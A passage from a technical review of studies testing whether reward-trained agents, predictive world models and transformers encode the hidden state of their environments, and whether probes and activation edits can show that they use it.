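Agents missed the state in 86 of the 103 permutation worlds (83%) and in 20 of the 50 others (40%). The paper's abstract gives 89 of 103, but its detailed results give 86. A permutation table is therefore a useful warning sign, but agents can fail without one. Allchin found no structural property that explains the other 20 failures. In most of those worlds, an early action's effect on the reward doesn't fade, so the credit argument doesn't apply.

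The "control" in the table is Allchin's measure of how far the agent can steer a world, given that it picks only some of the symbols. Control and permutation structure together perfectly separated hard worlds from easy ones in the original 15, which he mostly designed. The combination failed on the new worlds, where agents missed the state in 30 of the 38 permutation worlds it had classified as easy. This is a good reason to give the new worlds more weight than the original 15.

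The warning still held when Allchin changed the test. With the recovery threshold set anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, between 75% and 87% of permutation worlds fell below it. When he trained the probes on random play instead of the agents' own behaviour, 90% fell below the usual threshold. He also repeated the training on the first 33 worlds with a different recurrent design, which failed to recover the state in 22 of the 24 worlds where the original design had failed. These percentages don't apply to automata in general, because he deliberately included many permutation worlds, and the low-control kind makes up only about 1% of random automata that pass his filter.

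Agents that did not learn the state seldom did well. Their median score across the 106 worlds was 0.48, and they scored 0.85 or more in only two. We would expect this from the selection theorems, as long as the reward depends strongly enough on the state. The study is therefore mainly evidence that reward training can fail at both performance and representation, and much weaker evidence that agents commonly reach high reward without learning the state.

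Allchin also took nine automata from existing rules and records. Two came from checksum and divisibility rules: the barcode world and an automaton that checks whether a binary number is divisible by 7. Both were hard permutation automata. The other seven came from logs of real processes, such as loan applications, hospital billing and building permits. None of these was a permutation automaton, and agents learned them all. Allchin had picked the checksum rules because he expected them to be hard, and the logs produced very simple automata, so neither result shows how common the problem is in practice.

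### What closed the gap

Allchin tried to fix one hard case, the remainder after division by 5. He first added a symbol that leaves the state unchanged, so an agent that had reached a multiple of 5 could stay there on its own turns. In a separate experiment, he showed the agent the true state on about one step in ten. He also trained some of these agents with an extra loss for predicting their next observation.

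| Version of the world | Score | Probe margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| With a symbol that holds the state | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| With occasional glimpses of the state | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| With glimpses and the prediction loss | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The comparison agents trained on the true state reached about 0.47, and only the last version matched them. The holding symbol raised the score much more than it raised the probe margin, because an agent that can hold a good state has less need to keep counting.

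The glimpses make the task easier in a different way, by letting an agent start from the last glimpse and track the state for about ten steps on average instead of up to 32. With glimpses, training on the prediction loss works almost as well as training on labels, because the agent is sometimes predicting a symbol that identifies the state. Without them, the prediction loss was useless because the next bit is random and unrelated to the state. The first two rows are averages over three agents each and the last two over five, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

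### A missing state and a badly used one

Agents can score badly for different reasons. In the barcode world, the agent scored about 0.18 and the probe margin was 0.03, so the agent had no readable trace of the state. In a world that accepts only strings ending in 1000, the agent scored 0.41, but the margin was 0.62. Allchin calls the first failure a perception gap and the second a planning gap. Across the nine worlds where his agents clearly fell short, the margins ranged from 0.03 to 0.65, and it was almost impossible to tell from the scores which failure had occurred.

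The high margin in the "1000" world is weaker evidence of learning than a similar margin on parity would be. The state of the "1000" world depends on at most the last four bits, so a network can make it readable just by retaining its recent input.

Allchin also tested whether agents use a state that can be read from their activations, by editing those activations in a similar world that accepts strings ending in 101. Across five agents, the edit produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for an equally large edit in a random direction. The edit beat the random one in three of the five agents. Some agents labeled as having a "planning gap" therefore use the state to some degree but still play badly. In seven agents trained with the extra loss, the edit worked in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with at most 21% for random edits.

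### The same test on language models

Allchin also ran a preliminary version on Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from 2024. The model read each step as text from a tool, with arbitrary words for the symbols, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Unlike with the small recurrent networks, a probe could read part of the state from these models before any training on the task. After 8 steps, a probe on the untuned model with 3 billion parameters identified the remainder on division by 5 correctly 61% of the time, where chance is 20%. After 24 steps, its accuracy was near chance.

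Fine-tuning on the true state did not remove this limit. For the counters with three or more states, recovery fell from 0.48–0.62 at 8 steps to 0.13–0.25 at 24 steps. The model with 14 billion parameters did no better than the one with 1.5 billion. Allchin treats these figures as the result of one round of fine-tuning, not as the architecture's limit.

He then used PPO to train the 3-billion-parameter model in six runs on the 8-step remainder-by-7 task. Five of the six reached at least 95% of the best score. Four of those five later collapsed to below random play, and the fifth fell back to a middling score. He probed two of the collapsed models and could still read the state from them, so they still encoded it even though they played badly. No model earned high reward without encoding the state.

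This task also shows that an agent can score well while remembering little. One that remembers only the last symbol can get 71% of the best score, and one that remembers the last four can get 96%. The experiments used small models, short runs and no written reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to current language-model agents.

### Blind agents that formed maps

Agents trained by reward can also learn detailed encodings of their world that their designers did not specify. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real buildings. The agents could not see or feel the walls. They received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start, and could step forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. Each agent was a general-purpose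 recurrent network with no component designed for mapping.

The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in 18 buildings they had never encountered. Their path efficiency, which compares the path taken with the shortest route and counts a failure as zero, was 62.9%. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets had a path efficiency of 46%, even with perfect advice on whether to turn left or right. Agents that could use only their current observation almost never succeeded, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

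To test what this memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues let one agent reach the goal, then gave its final memory to a second agent starting from the same place. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%. This was 13 percentage points higher than in the two fairest comparisons, where the second agent began with an empty memory or with memory from an untrained network that had followed the same path. The transferred memory worked equally well for the journey back from the goal to the start, and the second agents cut across spaces where the first had never been.

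A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the memory. The predicted open space overlapped with the true open space by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network. The second agent and the drawing network each had their own training, which made them strong decoders of the memory. The controls show that the first agent had learned to store useful information about the layout, but they don't show that it consulted a map when it chose its actions.

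A linear probe could also detect whether the last action had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, but if collisions are much rarer or more common than free moves, always guessing the more frequent outcome would score well above 50%. The agents had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision when a step forward did not change their position as expected.

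The agents' maps left out what the goal didn't require. When an agent wandered into a dead end and came back, its memory kept a poorer record of the positions on that detour than of the rest of the route. This is why the second agents could skip the detours. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, found a similar selectivity in recurrent networks that learned to estimate the value of each action. As training went on, the networks' internal states shared more information with the belief state for variables that mattered to the best action and less for those that didn't.

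The results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. Memory from a trained sighted agent gave slightly worse floor plans than memory from an untrained one by the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but better ones by accuracy averaged over open and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%). A sighted agent can look at a wall again, so it has less reason to remember where the wall is. An agent's success at navigation therefore doesn't show that it holds a map.

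### Why navigation taught more than parity

The blind agents and Allchin's parity agents both had recurrent networks trained with versions of PPO, but their tasks differed in several ways that favoured the blind agents.

At every step, the agents received a reward equal to how much closer they had moved to the goal along the shortest walkable route, which the simulator calculated from the true floor plan. They were given no labels for where the walls were, so their map was spontaneous, but their reward depended on the walls throughout the episode. A parity agent, by contrast, receives only a single number as its reward, at the end of the episode.

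The effects of a move also last. No random bit moves the agent to another room, so a wrong turn in a corridor sets the agent back by the same amount whatever happens afterwards. Even a rough map helps, because knowing about one wall saves some steps, whereas a parity count that misses one random bit is useless.

The blind agents trained for about 2 billion steps, while Allchin's agents in the main setup trained for at most about 12 million. The amount of training probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since A2C agents learned nothing about parity in five times that many steps. His agents did learn the parity when rewarded at every step based on the true state, which suggests the reward matters more. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by training the blind agents with a single reward at the end of each episode.

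## What models trained to predict encode without being asked

Many networks learn by predicting what they will observe next instead of by earning reward. A parity agent gets one number per run to learn from, but a network that predicts camera images gets an error over thousands of pixel values at every step. Nobody has to decide in advance which facts matter, because any fact that improves a prediction lowers the error. These networks often encode far more of their world than agents that learn from reward alone, but they still leave out some facts that an outside observer can easily establish.

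### Why the next observation is not enough

Suppose a source repeats a cycle of three steps: it emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. A network starts receiving bits at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first two bits are 0 and 1, the random bit must come next. If they are 1 and 0, the 0 is either the random bit, in which case another 0 follows, or the start of the cycle, in which case a 1 follows. After either pair, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network that had to predict only that bit could treat the two pairs alike.

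The two histories lead to different predictions for the bit after that. Following 0 and 1, it is certain to be 0, while following 1 and 0, it is certain to be 1 if the bit in between was a 0, and random otherwise. A network that had merged the two histories would make worse predictions one step later, which training would penalise.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use this source to explain why a network trained only to predict the next symbol should learn about the more distant future. To predict as well as possible, a recurrent network must distinguish two histories if they imply different probabilities for anything it might observe later. Rosas and colleagues use the same rule to group histories in their smallest predictive model. The argument applies less strictly to transformers, because they can access earlier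 inputs.

The rule also shows when training to predict won't push a model to encode a fact. Allchin's prediction loss didn't help his agents by itself, because a perfect predictor of random bits doesn't need to track the state. A fact that does affect later observations may affect them so little that a network can ignore it and still predict well. The betting argument has the same limitation for bets with small margins.

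### Early evidence from Othello

The best-known early evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. It received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules.

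After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not simply memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

Nonlinear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong on only 1.7% of squares in the network's best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The network had therefore learned to encode the board without being trained to do so. For a network trained on a much smaller set of championship games, the lowest probe error was 9.4%, so the amount of data also mattered.

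Linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white had error rates above 20% in every layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the choice of labels caused the errors. When they relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it was, linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy. The network had learned a different but equivalent description of the board. A disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear function can't compute the colour from those two facts, just as it can't compute a string's parity from the parities of its two halves.

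The network also used its representation of the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the activations to change one disc in that representation from "yours" to "mine", then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.10 wrong or missing moves per board, versus 2.72 without the edit.

But predicting legal moves doesn't always require the whole board. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct moves before the layer where the complete board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may be enough when few empty squares remain. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predicted moves late in the game, so it probably used both the board and a simpler rule. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the Othello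 tests to several other language models.

### Belief states in small transformers

In Othello the moves determine the board exactly. Shai and colleagues tested sources whose hidden state a network can only estimate, so the best possible predictor has to track a belief state, meaning a probability for each hidden state. One source has three hidden states and emits three symbols. Its possible belief states, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal. They trained a small transformer on the source's output and fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in its last layer to the belief states. The map reproduced the fractal, which had appeared gradually during training. When they shuffled the belief states before fitting, the map put every point near the centre of the triangle.

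A second source emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next bit. The network still preserved distinctions between states that matter only for later bits. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between the network's encodings with the distances between the true belief states, and R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95. For the distances between next-bit predictions, it was only 0.31.

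For the second source, the full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. By the last layer, the network only has to produce the next prediction, so it can drop information that matters only for later ones. A researcher who probed only that layer would have wrongly concluded that the network didn't encode the belief state.

These sources had at most five hidden states. In a realistic world, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the network has activations, so the network would have to compress it. Shai and colleagues leave open what it would discard, and they did not test whether the network uses the belief states.

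### The same room with and without prediction

*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) was an early direct comparison of agents trained on reward alone with agents also trained to predict. The agents explored a simulated L-shaped room containing objects of up to 50 shapes and 10 colours. An agent earned a point for each object it visited, and once it had visited them all it could earn the points again. One agent learned from this reward alone, while two others also learned to predict what they would see several steps ahead. CPC|A had to tell the true future image from images from other episodes, and SimCore had to generate the future image.

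The probe was a separate network that received the agent's memory at the end of an episode and a question in English, such as "What shape is the red object?" Training the probe did not change the agent. The researchers also ran a baseline that received only the questions, and trained a comparison agent on the questions as well as the reward.

| Accuracy | All questions | Shape | Colour | Number of objects of a given shape |
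|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 29% | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Reward only | 31% | 4% | 10% | 34% |
| Reward and CPC\|A | 32% | 6% | 8% | 39% |
| Reward and SimCore | 60% | 72% | 81% | 39% |
| Reward and training on the questions | 63% | 96% | 81% | 45% |

All the agents typically visited every object more than once, so each had seen what it needed to answer the questions. The comparison agent scored 96% on shapes, so the architecture could learn them. Using deeper probes on the reward-only agent did not improve its results. Together, these checks make it likely that the reward-only agent did not retain the objects' shapes. It was rewarded for reaching new objects, whatever their shape.

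The CPC|A agent did no better on shapes and colours, so prediction alone was not enough. This is probably because it could often identify the true image from a few features that differ between episodes, whereas SimCore had to generate the whole scene. Counting was hard for every agent, including the one trained on the questions, so SimCore's low counting score can't be attributed to its training signal.

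### A ball that two simulators encode poorly

Later work probed models trained only to predict an environment. IRIS and DIAMOND are learned simulators of Atari games, which predict the screen after each action so that an agent can practise inside them. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 discrete codes and uses a transformer to predict the codes that follow. DIAMOND starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a predicted frame remains.

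Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, recorded both models' activations on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, then trained probes to recover positions and scores, using labels from the games' memory. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The table gives R² for linear probes on the best layer, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

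| Fact in Breakout | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paddle position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ball's horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball's height | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The two facts with perfect scores are just as easy to read from the raw pixels, so those scores are not evidence that the models learned anything. The ball's height is the worst encoded of the four, although a player who ignored it would soon lose. A nonlinear probe raised the scores for height only to 0.59 and 0.63. In Pong, both models encoded the ball's position with an R² of at least 0.95, which Zhang attributes to a simpler screen with no bricks. A small ball also changes few pixels, so a model can blur it without much increase in prediction error, however important the ball is to the game.

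It is less clear how much the models learned about the ball. The control probes on raw pixels and on an untrained model scored far below zero, which suggests they overfitted. The ball is visible in the pixels, so a better-fitted probe would probably have recovered some information about it. IRIS's compression stage, which comes before the transformer, gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02. Learning to compress frames was therefore enough to encode most of what the probe found.

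Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the directions that the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This is weak evidence that IRIS uses those directions to make its predictions, because he measured how much the predictions changed but not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. A large enough shift in almost any direction might change the predictions too.

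### Blocks that leave the camera's view

An object out of sight does not affect the next image, but it matters again when the camera turns back. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) tested how well the world model FloWM remembers such objects. FloWM is trained only to predict camera images. Its memory is a map of the floor around the agent, divided into 33 × 33 cells. The model keeps five copies of the map, one for objects that stand still and four for objects moving in either direction along the floor's two axes. At each step, it shifts each of those four copies by one cell in its direction.

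In the test, six coloured blocks slide around a room and bounce off the walls. FloWM receives 70 images and then predicts the next 70 steps from the agent's actions alone. A probe's output counts as correct only if it is a block's exact cell, so chance accuracy is below 0.1%. McMillen and Yilmaz compared FloWM with a conventional tracking program that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers. They gave the tracker nearly exact positions from the simulator, whereas FloWM worked from images.

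| Blocks out of view | FloWM | FloWM after fine-tuning on the new motions | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 89% | – | 91% |
| New videos: one cell per step along an axis | 73% | 39% | 90% |
| New videos: diagonal, one cell per step on each axis | 4% | 11% | 93% |
| New videos: two cells per step on some axis | 4% | 13% | 5% |

FloWM failed almost completely on blocks that moved diagonally or fast, because none of its five maps moves that way. Fine-tuning reduced its error in predicting images but barely improved its encoding of these blocks, and worsened its encoding of ordinary ones. The architecture is a more likely cause of the failure than the training signal, which did depend on where the blocks went because they could come back into view. The tracker also failed on fast blocks until McMillen and Yilmaz added one more permitted speed, which raised its accuracy to 94%.

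How much FloWM appears to remember depends partly on the probe. The 89% in the table comes from a probe with more than half as many adjustable weights as FloWM. A linear probe that read one cell at a time detected only 66% of the out-of-view blocks in the original videos, although it did almost as well as the larger probe on blocks in view. The larger probe may therefore have computed some of the hidden positions itself.

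FloWM also did better on blocks within the camera's field of view, at 96.5%, even though it received no images during this phase. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute this to a step in which FloWM generates its predicted image and writes it back into its memory. The step adds no new information about the world, but it seems to make the information the model already has easier to read.

### Merging two outcomes at no cost

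Some recent world models avoid predicting every pixel by predicting a latent state, a list of numbers that an encoder computes from each image. A predictor forecasts the next latent state from the current one and the action. But the encoder also produces the target that the predictor has to match, so training can reduce the error by making the target easier to predict. In the extreme case, the encoder gives every image the same latent state, which makes the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Engineers add penalties to prevent this total collapse, but a model can still give particular outcomes the same latent state.

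*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can merge different outcomes into one latent state without increasing its prediction error. Suppose a robot pushes a block either left (action −1) or right (action +1) from the same starting point, and the resulting images differ. If the encoder gives both images the same latent state, the predictor can output that state for either action, with zero error on these two transitions. The latent state then doesn't show which way the block went. A model that had to generate the next image from that state would get at least one of the two images wrong.

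Their remedy is to make the model also work out which action the robot took from the latent states before and after it. If the two outcomes share a latent state, this part of the model receives the same input in both cases and has to give the same answer, b. Let the robot take action a₁ with probability p and action a₂ otherwise, and let ā be the average action, pa₁ + (1 − p)a₂. The expected squared error is then

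p(b − a₁)² + (1 − p)(b − a₂)² = (b − ā)² + p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₂)².

The best answer, b = ā, removes the first term but not the second. In the example, both actions are equally likely, so the error can't fall below 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1. For actions with several components, the same bound applies to the squared error averaged over the components. Merging the two outcomes added no error in forward prediction, but it does here, and training can avoid that error only by representing the two outcomes differently.

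The proposition shows that a model can merge outcomes without penalty, but not that training will lead it to do so. Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that something similar happens in practice. In Push-T, a simulated task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The researchers trained models on the same recorded movements, drawn in either one visual style or 24. Without action prediction, planning succeeded 72.2% of the time with one style and 9.1% with 24. With action prediction, the rates were 87.5% and 77.2%. The benefit was 10 to 15 percentage points on Cube, while on Reacher every model already succeeded every time.

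Predicting actions preserves only the distinctions that help identify the action. Suppose a lamp in the robot's room turns red or green at random at every step. Its colour is unrelated to the robot's action, so merging the two colours does not make the action harder to predict. Merging them also makes the next latent state easier to predict, because the model no longer has to forecast a random event. An outside observer could read the lamp's colour from any image, but neither part of the training would encourage the model to encode it.

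### Positions without velocities

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* tests whether latent models recover the true state of very simple worlds. It calls a model faithful if the next latent state it predicts matches the encoding of what happens next in the world, and if no two states of the world share a latent state. The second condition rules out the merger that Shi and colleagues describe.

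The test covered three models, each trained four times per condition, on tasks such as swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct images and predict reward, TD-MPC2 predicts latent states and reward, and LeWM predicts only latent states. Nonlinear probes read positions and angles well, with errors mostly between 0% and 7% of those of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Errors for velocities were between 3% and 22%, and were consistently higher for models trained on images than for models given the true state as input. A single image doesn't show how fast a pole is falling, so the model has to compute the speed from more than one image.

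Inaccurate velocities make longer predictions drift. On the pole-balancing task, the predictions of all three image-trained models diverged from the real movement within 30 steps (0.6 seconds). DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could still earn high rewards, but they also learn a controller from the reward, and this controller may rely on shortcuts or contain predictive information of its own. LeWM has no such controller and plans directly with its predictions, which were too inaccurate for it to do well.

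A model can also score well on probes but predict poorly, because it can encode the state of its world without accurately modeling how that state changes. In one demonstration, the latent state was an exact copy of the true state, but the rule for updating it contained noise. Every fact could still be recovered perfectly with probes, while the predictions and the reward got worse.

### Whether a network that predicts orbits has learned gravity

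Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets from geometric patterns, and Isaac Newton later derived those patterns from a law of force. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

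Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit network on small sets of examples for a new task and studied how it generalised. They chose this method over ordinary probes because many different descriptions of a world may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which of them the network relies on. A network that had learned the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities) should give similar answers for similar states and different answers for different ones. Across 100 such tasks, the orbit network did neither reliably.

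They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions of the force's strength. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of which was Newton's law. Three of them did not include the distance between the planet and its star. A comparison model that received the true state recovered the correct law from every sample.

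Unlike the orbit network, the comparison model received the planets' masses directly. The gravitational force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a record of positions contains little information about that mass because a light planet follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass. The missing information could explain some of the orbit network's errors, but not why formulas for its predictions left out the distance, which anyone can calculate from the positions.

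Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on Othello with five kinds of network. They gave each board a random label, fine-tuned the networks on a few examples, and checked whether games that led to the same board got the same label and whether different boards got different labels. After training on Othello moves, all five networks were worse at telling different boards apart than untrained copies. They tended to confuse boards with the same legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, its incorrect boards often still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

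This result seems to conflict with the earlier Othello probes, which could read nearly the whole board. Two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves later, so a good predictor should represent them differently in some layer. But Shai and colleagues found that a network's last layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next prediction. If fine-tuning builds mainly on the last layer, it could miss board information that probes can read from the middle layers. None of these studies tested this explanation.

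In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damages what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment, but froze the network and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. They tested every method on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the range of the network's original training.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
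|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Internò and colleagues then found that fine-tuning had made a planet's speed and its distance from the star harder to read from the most altered parts of the network, but not mass. They think the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, led the network to discard quantities it would need elsewhere. This would fit with the formulas that contained masses but no distance. But it explains the failure on our own solar system more easily than it explains the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues used 10,000 systems for those.

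Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In a simulation of exploding stars, all the networks that Internò and colleagues tested predicted the next state badly, and linear probes could barely read the gas's energy, with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18% because the network learned the answer from the labels during the test. Fine-tuning does not always distort the result, though. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the two methods gave almost the same correlation (0.83 for the probe and 0.81 for fine-tuning).

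The linear probe shows that the orbit network's activations contain a good approximation of the force, but not that the network has learned the law of gravity. Force is proportional to acceleration, and over short steps a planet's acceleration can be estimated by subtraction from three successive positions. A network that encoded two recent positions and its prediction of the next could therefore contain the force without representing any rule about distance. The formula that Internò and colleagues recovered from the probe included the correct inverse-square term, but also a remainder that isn't part of Newton's law. They also list no untrained copy of the network among their baselines for orbits, so it is hard to say how much of the correlation came from training.

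The two findings can both be true. Vafa and colleagues measured whether the network builds on the Newtonian state when it learns something new, which matters to a scientist who wants to fine-tune it for another problem. Their negative result does not show that the network lacked the state beforehand. The frozen probe tests that better, but it can't show that the network would apply the force to a new task, or even that it uses the force to predict orbits.

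The failure may also depend on how the network was set up. Internò and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which transformers learned Newtonian physics almost perfectly when they predicted positions as continuous numbers, were trained with added noise, and used only a short stretch of past positions. Shortening the history makes sense if the original network was fitting the shapes of orbits, as Kepler did, rather than calculating forces, as Newton did. A network can extend the shape of an orbit from a long record of positions, but with only the last few it has to calculate how the planet's motion is changing.

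## Facts that are encoded and not used

A linear probe can read the gravitational force from a network that predicts orbits. But to find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change its activations and see what happens to its output.

### Why a probe cannot show use

A frictionless pendulum keeps the same energy as it swings. If its angle is θ and its velocity is ω, its energy in suitable units is

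H = ½ω² − g cos θ,

where g is the strength of gravity. A network that predicts the next angle and velocity from the current ones does not need to calculate H, because θ and ω already determine what happens next. But its hidden units compute many curved functions of θ and ω, and some weighted sum of them may come very close to H. A probe finds the weights for that sum. If no later layer computes the same sum, an observer can read the energy from the activations although no part of the network does.

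*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions in the activations. A probe's accuracy therefore can't show which direction affects the output, if any does.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches between what probes can read and what the network uses in vision transformers that count the objects in an image. These networks process an image in patches and collect the answer in a separate summary token. In the last layers, probes could read the count accurately from patches that contained objects, but replacing those patches' activations did not change the answer, apparently because the network had by then stopped copying information from the patches to the summary token. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the object patches,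 yet replacing their activations did affect the answer, so a poor probe score doesn't rule out that the network uses the information.

### Erasing, shifting and exchanging

Suppose a parity agent stores whether the count is even or odd as a position along one direction in its activations, with −1 for even and +1 for odd. If a is the vector of activations and v is a vector of length one in that direction, the position is the dot product v·a, a weighted sum of the activations. The count is now odd, so the agent is about to pick 1 as its last bit. Researchers can edit the activations in several ways.

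| Edit | New activations | New position | What an agent that uses the count should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the direction | a − (v·a)v | 0 | Choose without regard to the count |
| Shift along it by −2 | a − 2v | −1 | Pick 0 |
| Exchange with a run a′ whose count is even | a + (v·a′ − v·a)v | −1 | Pick 0 |

For each edit, researchers run the network up to the chosen layer, change the activations, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with that of an unedited run. They then repeat the test with an equally large change in a random direction. Almost any large change might alter the agent's choice, so the edit is evidence that the agent uses the encoded fact only if it produces the predicted change more often than random edits do.

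Erasing tests only whether the output depends on the direction, while shifting and exchanging also test whether the output changes as the fact predicts.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a test that erases groups of features from a model's activations. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features out of many. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe, or the same number of random features. Many of the features that helped the probe therefore seemed to have little effect on behaviour.

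All three edits can mislead. Erasing the count puts the parity agent at position 0, which it has never occupied, so the later layers may be reacting to the unfamiliar activations instead of the missing count. If the agent has a second copy of the count, erasing one copy might change nothing. A shift has to be the right size. Bush and colleagues found that their edits to the Sokoban agent worked less well when they were too weak or too strong. They suggest that the strong ones pushed the activations outside their normal range.

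Exchanging uses a value from a real run, but that value may never normally occur with the rest of the activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of edit often produce activations unlike the network's natural ones. In constructed examples, such an edit switched on a normally inactive pathway, and the output still changed as the researchers' hypothesis predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common this is in practice. It also cites a proof that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may transform the activations flexibly enough before exchanging them. The transformation therefore needs limits, as a probe does.

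An edit that has no effect can be equally misleading. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used an edit to try to steer a language model's written reasoning towards a different answer. To check the method, the researchers also applied the edit at the point where the model gives its answer, where it should certainly have worked. It changed none of 400 answers there, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model used the fact.

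### Accurate probes that point the wrong way

A failed edit may also be the probe's fault. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a very accurate probe can point in a direction that has no effect on the output. An ordinary linear probe picks the weights that make its error as small as possible, and a ridge probe adds a penalty, λ, on large weights. If the activations are described by directions that are uncorrelated with one another, the probe's weight on each direction is

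w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the fact, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, and n is the number of samples.

Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the probe's target. A second has a variance of only 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, which could be due to chance. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the second direction. With a penalty of λ/n = 0.01, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.1.

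Emneby and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on the small transformer in which Shai and colleagues had found belief states. They also tested Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, on completing the birth years of 8,000 people. For comparison, they trained a direction on the effects of the edits, not on how well it could be read. The steering error in the table is the squared difference between the output after an edit and the output the edit should have produced.

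| Network and fact | Direction | Reading error | Steering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, belief state | Ordinary probe | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| | Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| | Trained on the edits' effects | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B, birth year | Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| | Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| | Trained on the edits' effects | 0.69 | 6.4 |

For Llama, an error of 13.7 is the same as the error with no edit. The ordinary probe had the lowest reading error on both networks but could not steer either of them. The ridge probe shows that the small transformer uses its belief states. A researcher who had tried only the ordinary probe would have concluded that the transformer does not use them.

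Testing the probe on new data doesn't reliably catch this problem. On held-out sequences, the ordinary probe's error in reading the belief state was still only about a tenth of the ridge probe's. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the ridge penalty by how well the edits work. They prove that ordinary probes are prone to this failure, but not that ridge probes always find the directions a network uses.

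### A pendulum network that ignores the energy

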